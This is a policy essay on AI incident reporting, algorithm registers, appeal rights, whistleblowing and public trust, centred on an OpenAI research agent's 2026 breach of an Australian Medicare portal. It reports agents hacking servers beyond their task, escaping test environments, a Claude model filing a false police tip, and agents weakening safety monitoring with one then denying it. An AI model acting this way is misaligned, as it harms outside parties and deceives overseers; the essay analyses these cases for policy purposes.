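Aviation has separate channels for accidents and near misses. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must tell the National Transportation Safety Board about an accident immediately. People can report near misses voluntarily to a system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports. Its promise of confidentiality is easier to believe because it doesn't regulate pilots.

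Accidents are too serious for reporting to be optional, and wreckage is hard to hide. But often only the person who made the mistake knows about a near miss. A duty to report it would be almost impossible to enforce, so the system protects people who report honestly.

AI developers have had few duties of the first kind and little protection of the second. An incident in Australia this year shows how reporting works when it depends on the company's goodwill.

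### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an AI agent to research how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent struggled to find the published figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

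The portal is separate from the systems that handle claims, payments and personal information, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was using for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. So this failure harmed an outside party even though the model had never been released.

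| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the government's cyber security centre | 88 |
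| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses the breach in public | 97 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which led it to search the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The National (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity itself and told law enforcement, but The National could not establish whether OpenAI had told the US authorities anything. Services Australia had not noticed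 the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

Kwon also explained why OpenAI waited another four weeks after it knew. He said the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He now thinks it is better to give partial information early. The September email supports that view, because it was still incomplete after the extra weeks. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but by October EconoTimes was reporting, from OpenAI's own account, that the model had obtained some.

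The email went to an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

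### How late were the other disclosures?

Medicare was one of several cases. OpenAI told the inquiry that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned of many of these cases at least three months after they happened.

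Anthropic has also had delays in detecting and reporting failures. It had already disclosed four cases in which Claude reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet. On 9 October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In July one Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

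These cases don't establish a typical delay, because they include only incidents that the companies found and chose to disclose. They do show that detection can take a lot of work. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated chips to run AI models that did much of the reading. A smaller developer couldn't afford this, and a developer that keeps its logs for only a few weeks would have no older logs to search.

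### What the Rapid Review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the breach with the country's cyber security agencies, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, the review was to consider who should report what to whom, at what threshold, and whether existing penalties were adequate. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and its findings later, in the full report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

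The review finds the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but calls the company's engagement since then constructive. It also criticises the government, whose well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity were not designed to recognise or handle an incident like this one. Officials were slow to consider what the breach meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was novel.

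The tabled emails fit that finding. Services Australia's security staff treated the message as a report of a "potential vulnerability", checked it and started to fix it. That was a sensible response to a weakness in a website, but it didn't prompt anyone to ask why an American company's model was breaking into government servers, or whether it had broken into others. The Prime Minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Staff then worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

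Three of the recommendations deal with reporting and its consequences:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, among other things.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to "explore options" to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers and others who disclose them.
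- Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to criminal law. The options include penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence for a developer whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

None of these creates a duty. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, and Albanese told reporters that they "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). On its face, accepting recommendation 3 commits the government only to considering mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no reporting rule and no start date. However, Albanese went further than the review and promised a new regulator and compulsory protections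 in AI legislation. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

Recommendations 4 and 8 could interfere with each other. Under the review's proposal, the new protections would resemble Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use information a company volunteers about a cyberattack. Those rules don't cover criminal offences. If the new protections copy that exception, a company that reports promptly could give prosecutors evidence, so its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

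Aviation protects reports of near misses but not of accidents or crimes. The same rule could work for AI, since the proposed offence applies only when a model does harm. A company could then safely report an agent that got into a server and damaged nothing. But the company would have to decide early whether the incident was a near miss, and OpenAI took weeks to establish what its agent had done.

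Supporters of criminal liability think fines won't change the behaviour of rich AI companies, an argument the AI researcher Toby Walsh made to the Guardian (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June Medicare breach. When reporters asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese didn't answer directly.

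### Reporting clocks

Several laws now set deadlines for AI companies to report incidents. The laws differ in which event starts the reporting period, and most were not written with an incident like the Medicare one in mind.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Not in practice; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
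| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025; the AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
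| California, SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
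| New York, RAISE Act | A similar "critical safety incident", or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services | No; it starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Australia, existing law | An intrusion into a firm's own systems | 72 hours | The government | Yes |
| Australia, proposed | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among others | Not decided | Not decided | No |

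Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this summer's amendments delayed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a vendor of hiring software has nothing to report under it yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on sale before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies them.

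When Article 73 takes effect, it will cover harms that the American laws leave out. If the retailer's software illegally rejects disabled applicants, that could count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, even though nobody was injured. The harm can also be indirect. Standard Intelligence gives the example of a system that analyses a patient's condition wrongly and misleads the doctor who makes the final decision.

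DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was an attempt to clarify them before the reporting duty began. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. The draft template has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes a separate template for general-purpose models.

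New York's law became much more like California's during the legislative process. The governor said the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief, both advantages over California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The reasonable-belief standard may matter more, because a company that must report only definite incidents can delay reporting while it investigates. The reporting duty covers all frontier developers, not just the largest, according to Davis Polk.

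### Would Medicare have counted?

OpenAI probably had no duty to meet any of these deadlines, but it would have missed them all if they had applied and had been counted from 12 August. New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the EU code's cybersecurity deadline 17 August and California's 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

The breach doesn't fit California's definition. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but that counts only if someone dies or is injured. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model can be a catastrophic risk, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and no such harm occurred. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer, but published accounts describe the agent getting past the government's barriers, not tricking OpenAI. The result would be the same in New York,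 even with its reporting law in force, because a reasonable belief has to be about the same kind of event.

In October, OpenAI disclosed a case in which, ABC News reported, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. Under California's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to report this only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide whether a case meets that threshold, and outsiders may never learn that it had to decide.

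Article 73 wouldn't have applied either. A research agent in training is not a high-risk system, and the incident happened outside the EU.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring a report, because the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. There are at least three reasons the deadline may not have applied: the server was in Australia, the model was not on the market, and the breach may not have been serious enough. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The code would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, whose server was still vulnerable.

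Australia's disclosure rules put the duty to disclose a breach on the organisation that was breached, so they don't help if that organisation hasn't noticed. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore advises organisations that suspect an AI provider has compromised their systems to notify the provider and ask for more information. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to.

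In the Medicare case, no law clearly obliged OpenAI to notify the Australian government. Such a duty would have helped, but less than the Prime Minister's anger at the delay suggests. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of learning of the failure on 12 August, Services Australia would have been told on day 57 instead of day 83. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI knew, so no such deadline would have started. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work and to keep logs. It would also have to name a contact who reads reports immediately.

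### Harm or behaviour?

The Medicare case falls outside these laws mainly because it did little harm. Most of the definitions are based on harm, which is fairly easy to recognise, and this keeps regulators from being flooded with trivial reports. But the harm was small because of what happened to be on the server. The same agent had already tried to get non-public medical data from another agency. If it had succeeded and found patients' records, the case might have been serious under the EU's definition, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same.

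A law could instead require companies to report certain behaviour, such as their AI getting into someone else's computer system without permission. Recommendation 3 takes a similar approach by including "misaligned behaviour", but that term alone is too broad. It could cover an agent that deletes the wrong file in a test, and a developer that runs billions of tests would produce more reports than anyone could read. Unauthorised access to an outsider's system is a much narrower trigger, and it would have covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's hundred-odd notifications suggest that a regulator could handle the volume, at least if most reports were short.

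The EU's code treats near misses mainly as background to reports of serious incidents. A company reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The code doesn't require a report for a near miss that isn't linked to a serious incident.

### A common form

Companies that operate worldwide may soon have to describe the same incident to several regulators in different terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make such reports comparable. The framework has 29 criteria in eight groups, and only a few of the criteria are compulsory. The criteria include the date, the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, and technical details such as the data, the model and its task. The framework drew on the OECD's earlier scheme for classifying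 AI systems, its portal for product recalls and existing incident databases.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. On the published facts, the Medicare case looks more like a hazard, though someone could argue that breaking into the server harmed property. The OECD framework covers the case either way, but California's law does not.

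But the OECD can't make anyone fill in the form. The framework has no deadline and no regulator to enforce it, and each country decides whether to adopt it and what to require. It helps with what to include in a notification, and it helps countries share lessons because investigators in one can search for similar cases in another, but it wouldn't have got the email to Canberra any sooner.

### What incident databases can measure

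Without compulsory reporting, the public record of AI failures comes mostly from journalism. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports of harm from the news and from people who submit them. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles. Both are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened. An auditor about to test hiring software can look up how earlier tools went wrong, and a buyer can check whether a vendor appears repeatedly.

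They are bad at showing how often failures happen. The number of entries depends on four things:

entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share made public

An incident database that relies on press reports can record more failures of a tool even as the tool becomes safer. Suppose people use a tool a million times in a year and it fails once in every 10,000 uses, or 100 times. If people notice half of these failures and the press reports a tenth of those, the database gains five entries. The next year, use doubles and the failure rate halves, so the tool again fails 100 times, and people again notice half of the failures. But journalists have become more interested in the tool and now report 30% of those, so the database gains 15 entries, three times as many as the year before.

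A database that relies on news also covers failures unevenly. It would have had nothing about the Medicare breach until late September, and then many articles about that one event. It would probably never include the case of a woman whose application the hiring software wrongly rejected, because neither she nor the retailer knows the software made a mistake.

Reports required by law could fill part of this gap if regulators share what they receive. California must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, but its definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that the first summary may be nearly empty even if failures occurred. Aviation regulators calculate accident rates by dividing accidents by flights or hours flown. Only developers have the equivalent figure for AI agents, so a reporting law could require them to submit the number of hours their agents spent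 with live internet access alongside each year's incidents.

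## What can the public see, and how can people challenge a decision?

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit. A model confuses her with a well-paid person of the same name and marks her claim as probably fraudulent. An official sees the warning and refuses the claim. She could clear up the mistake in five minutes if she knew that a model had flagged her claim and whose earnings it had used.

Governments publish two kinds of document that might help her. An algorithm register lists individual systems, while a transparency statement describes more generally how an organisation uses AI.

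### What a register entry can tell a reader

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023) is the template for the UK's register. Its guidance includes an invented entry for a council that uses software to assign about 3,000 children a year to secondary schools. The entry's short first part is for the general public and covers what the software does and whom to contact. The longer second part, for readers such as journalists and campaigners, names the official in charge and the supplier. It also covers how staff use the results, what data the model needs, how it treats different groups, what the risks are and how to appeal.

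Parents in the example have two weeks to appeal, and are likely to win only if the software applied the admissions criteria wrongly. The software gives council staff an explanation of each child's place, including a map for checking travel times. The entry doesn't mention giving this explanation to parents, although a family whose journey the software overestimated would need it. An entry describes how a tool works in general, so people can learn from it that they may appeal, but not whether they have grounds to.

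It also helps only people who look it up. Participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a 2021 study for the UK government, wanted as much information as possible made available, but expected experts such as journalists and researchers to examine it for them. The study calls algorithmic transparency a "very low engagement topic". Experts may find a fault that affects thousands of people, but they won't check one woman's earnings, so she needs to learn about the model from the refusal letter itself.

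### Who has to file?

The table compares three official lists. The UK rules come from the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), and the US rules come from the White House budget office (OMB)'s *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The counts of UK and US entries come from *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026).

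| | UK register (ATRS) | US federal inventories | EU database of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Central government departments, and public bodies that serve or deal with the public | Federal agencies, every year | Providers of most high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them |
| What they list | Tools in pilot or full use that significantly influence decisions about people or deal with the public directly | AI uses at any stage, from development to recent retirement | Systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
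| Main exemptions | Councils and police forces; details that freedom of information law would protect | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, national security systems and most pure research | Private companies that only use a system; entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control are not public |
| Entries | 133 in mid-2026 | 3,611 for 2025 | None due before December 2027 |

The totals reflect the reporting rules more than how much AI each government uses. Only 1,818 of the American entries were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18 a year earlier, after it started to include research projects. It told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

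The UK register had fewer than ten entries in 2022. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published entries for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. That does not cover newer tools or the public bodies attached to departments. Das and Guha also compared the register with a Europe-wide collection that lists 135 British uses of AI, and matched only six. Their method will have missed some matches, and the collection may include council tools that nobody has to register, but someone who relied on the register alone would still miss many uses of AI.

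The American form includes a question about whether people can appeal, but only for "high-impact" uses in full operation. High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory. Agencies decided that another 110 uses looked high-impact but weren't, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. An American agency could give the same reason in the woman's case, since an official made the final decision on her claim. Agencies also left much of the form blank, filling in an average of 55% of the fields that Das and Guha examined.

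Job applicants will be able to use the EU database to look up the vendor of a hiring tool, but not to find out which private employers use it.

### What Australia's statements reveal

Since February 2025, most Australian federal departments and agencies have had to publish a transparency statement. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) tested whether the public could find these statements and learn anything from them.

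They began in August 2025 with automated Google searches of government websites, as a technically skilled member of the public might. Then they took a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched those sites with software and by hand. In November the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave them its own list of 92 bodies that it apparently considered compliant, including one that had stopped operating in 2014.

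The researchers ended up with 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and a member of the team read and coded them all.

| Finding | Statements (of 110) |
|---|---|
| The body says it doesn't use AI | 14 |
| A reader can't tell whether it uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official | 11 |
| An official exists, but with no role or contact details | 7 |
| Nothing about human oversight | 14 |
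| Repeats or paraphrases the official standard on dealings with the public | 19 |

They also found no statement for 30 bodies that may be covered by the policy, including the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Reserve Bank. The figure of 30 is an upper estimate, because nobody had published a list of the bodies covered.

The 19 copied answers show that a body can comply with the standard without making clear how its AI affects the public. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it doesn't use AI in ways that the public may directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. This could mean that its AI has no effect on the public, or that AI strongly influences decisions which an official then approves. The woman's refusal would fit the second reading. The standard is at fault because it combines several questions. IP Australia did better by describing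 a specific tool, an automated trade mark checker that the public uses directly.

In March, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) acted on one recommendation by putting links to the statements in one place. A new version of the policy requires agencies to keep a register of their more significant AI uses and assess the impact of each one every year, but they don't have to describe the register or the assessments in their public statements. Agencies should therefore soon have written records of much of what outsiders want to know.

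### Are registers just paperwork?

Critics say registers create an appearance of accountability while officials fill in forms that nobody checks. In the UK register, for example, two police forces published an entry in 2022 for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, and promised an impact assessment before they deployed it. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that by 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry. Outsiders learned from other sources that the tool was on hold.

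Departments face no automatic penalty for failing to publish a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). When they seek approval for some digital spending, they have to explain how they will meet the ATRS requirement, but answering "no" doesn't lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

The best evidence in favour of algorithm registers comes from the Netherlands. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen. She found that watchdogs got little from the register entries, but that writing them made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Outsiders sometimes benefit too. According to Pi and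 colleagues, Amnesty International UK used the British register when it investigated police algorithms.

Entries also take little time to write. The UK guidance estimates three to five hours per entry once the team has the information, so writing all 133 would have taken at most about 670 hours. That time is worth spending even if only a few entries make a team reconsider its tool. But the Dutch findings concern what officials think about while they fill in the form, and don't show that people get better decisions.

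Stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily let the public see more. In China, companies can't legally launch a public-facing AI service until they have registered it, and they have to give the regulator a detailed security assessment. The register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. The public can see little more than the name, type and purpose of each algorithm, in Word documents that people have to download and search themselves.

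### From refusal to court

The woman's rights to challenge the refusal depend on where she lives and how much the official contributed to the decision. The EU column draws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, and the UK column draws on data protection law as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. All three columns also draw on ordinary benefits law.

| Step | EU | UK | Australia |
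|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | If the decision was solely automated; from December 2027, also if a high-risk system helped to make it | If no human was meaningfully involved | No individual notice; from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computers make or substantially help to make |
| Explanation | The logic of a solely automated decision; under Article 86, also the AI's role in a partly automated one | Information about a solely automated decision; reasons for a benefit decision | Reasons for a benefit decision |
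| Human review | For solely automated decisions, though the details depend on national law | For solely automated decisions; also reconsideration of most benefit decisions | Internal review by an officer |
| Complaint | Data protection authority; also the AI Act's market surveillance authority | Data protection regulator; Parliamentary Ombudsman, through an MP | Commonwealth Ombudsman; information commissioner, on privacy |
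| Court | National courts and tribunals | First-tier Tribunal; judicial review | Administrative Review Tribunal; Federal Court on points of law |

She may be stopped at the first step, because the department can say that an official made the decision and so it had no duty to tell her about the model. In the EU she can reply that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case in 2023. But she can't use this argument unless she knows that a score exists. Australia's new rule covers partly automated decisions, but she would have to read the department's privacy policy, which wouldn't tell her what happened to her own claim.

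Article 86 of the AI Act would help her most with the second step. It entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list covers public benefits. But EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article will have little effect until the rules on which systems count as high-risk start in December 2027. In the UK and Australia, which have no equivalent, she can get reasons for the refusal, such as "undeclared earnings", without learning that they came from a model.

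In all three places, she can also try to find the mistake by asking the department for the personal data it holds about her, which she would normally get within about a month. The other person's salary might well be in the file.

The third step works only if the reviewer looks beyond the fraud flag, because someone who sees nothing else will probably reach the same conclusion. In the EU, the GDPR guarantees human intervention when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. Benefits agencies usually rely on a national law instead, which must provide its own safeguards, so her protection depends on the country.

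Complaints rarely get anyone their money. Ombudsmen in the UK and Australia can investigate and recommend a remedy but can't overturn the refusal. A European data protection authority can order the department to obey data protection law but doesn't award benefits. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority only has to take her complaint into account in its own work.

British and Australian tribunals can look at the facts afresh, so a claimant could win her benefit by proving what she earns, even if nobody explains the model. But winning her case doesn't oblige the department to fix the model for anyone else. To challenge the system as a whole, she would normally need judicial review, which is expensive and, in England and Wales, has a time limit of at most three months. Weatherall and colleagues think Australian courts are unlikely to grant a remedy for a breach of the government's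 AI policy alone.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, shows that a flawed system can continue unchanged even when people win individual cases. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was unemployed and rightly on benefits. She had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that such averages couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, the ruling stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued until late 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76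 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 criticised the government's reluctance to legislate safeguards for automated decisions, according to ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*.

### Whistleblowers in AI companies

None of these routes helps with a model that only a company's own staff use. If the model misbehaves, the public may depend on an employee to speak up, which can be risky for the employee. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. A month later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because they focus on illegal activity and much of what worried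 the signatories was legal.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act.

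SB 53 would not protect an engineer who tells Apollo Research's embedded evaluators that her team switched off a monitor, because outside evaluators aren't on that list.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, and an employer that dismisses them has to prove it had another reason. However, the report has to concern a breach of the law. British law also protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, and Australian company law protects those who report a danger to the public, but neither was written with AI in mind.

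An OpenAI employee in California who had told Services Australia about the Medicare breach in August, four weeks before the company did, might not have been protected. SB 53 wouldn't have covered her, because the breach was nowhere near a catastrophe and a foreign agency isn't on its list of recipients. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal, but a court might not have counted an Australian agency.

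## Do safeguards make people trust AI more?

Most people say safeguards increase trust in AI, but in experiments, certificates and mathematical proofs have often made little difference to how much people trust an AI system. Trust can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

### What people tell pollsters

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed people online in 47 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI such as chatbots, AI in healthcare, or AI for hiring and promotion. People were most willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) and least willing to trust it in hiring (42%). The accountancy firm KPMG, which would benefit from more demand for assurance, helped to fund the study, but the university team worked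 independently.

The table compares the main result with four American polls from 2026. The first three come from a comparison in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The fourth, by the research centre AP-NORC, comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Survey | People and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | "How willing are you to trust AI?", often about a specific use | 46% willing, 35% unwilling, 19% neither |
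| Pew | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 US adults, 19–23 March | Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Ipsos | 2,545 US adults, 9–13 October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about 25% at the right pace |

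Roser found more negative than positive views of AI in all five surveys he compared. He used only polls with random samples, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. The answer choices also affect results, since many people choose a middle answer if there is one. But Pew offered the same choices in 2021 and 2026, and the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about 2:1 to more than 5:1.

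The American questions measure hope, worry and views on speed rather than trust. A translator may worry about AI because she has found that it does her job well. Gallup and Bentley University came closer to measuring trust in a 2026 survey, in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

The share of people willing to trust AI also varies widely between countries, from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. It averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. But the survey was online, so it missed people without internet access, who are more common in poorer countries and may see AI differently.

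People almost everywhere want more regulation of AI. In the Melbourne study, 70% said AI needs regulation, and only 43% thought current rules and safeguards were adequate. Support for different forms of regulation ranged from 76% for international law to 64% for a dedicated, independent AI regulator. In the United States, about eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

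Gillespie and colleagues also asked people whether eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Most (86%) said a right to opt out of having their data used would. Between 82% and 84% said the same of six others, including monitoring for accuracy, clear accountability and a human who can overrule the system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. But in recent polling cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment by companies and direct testing by the government.

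The question about the eight safeguards makes it easy to say yes. Respondents could endorse every one without giving anything up, and few people would say that monitoring a system for accuracy makes them trust it less. Respondents also had to predict their own reactions, which people often do badly.

### What happens when people see a seal

A better test is to show a safeguard to some people and not to others. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) did this with 520 people in Germany in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked participants to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank to invest. Whatever they kept would lose value to inflation.

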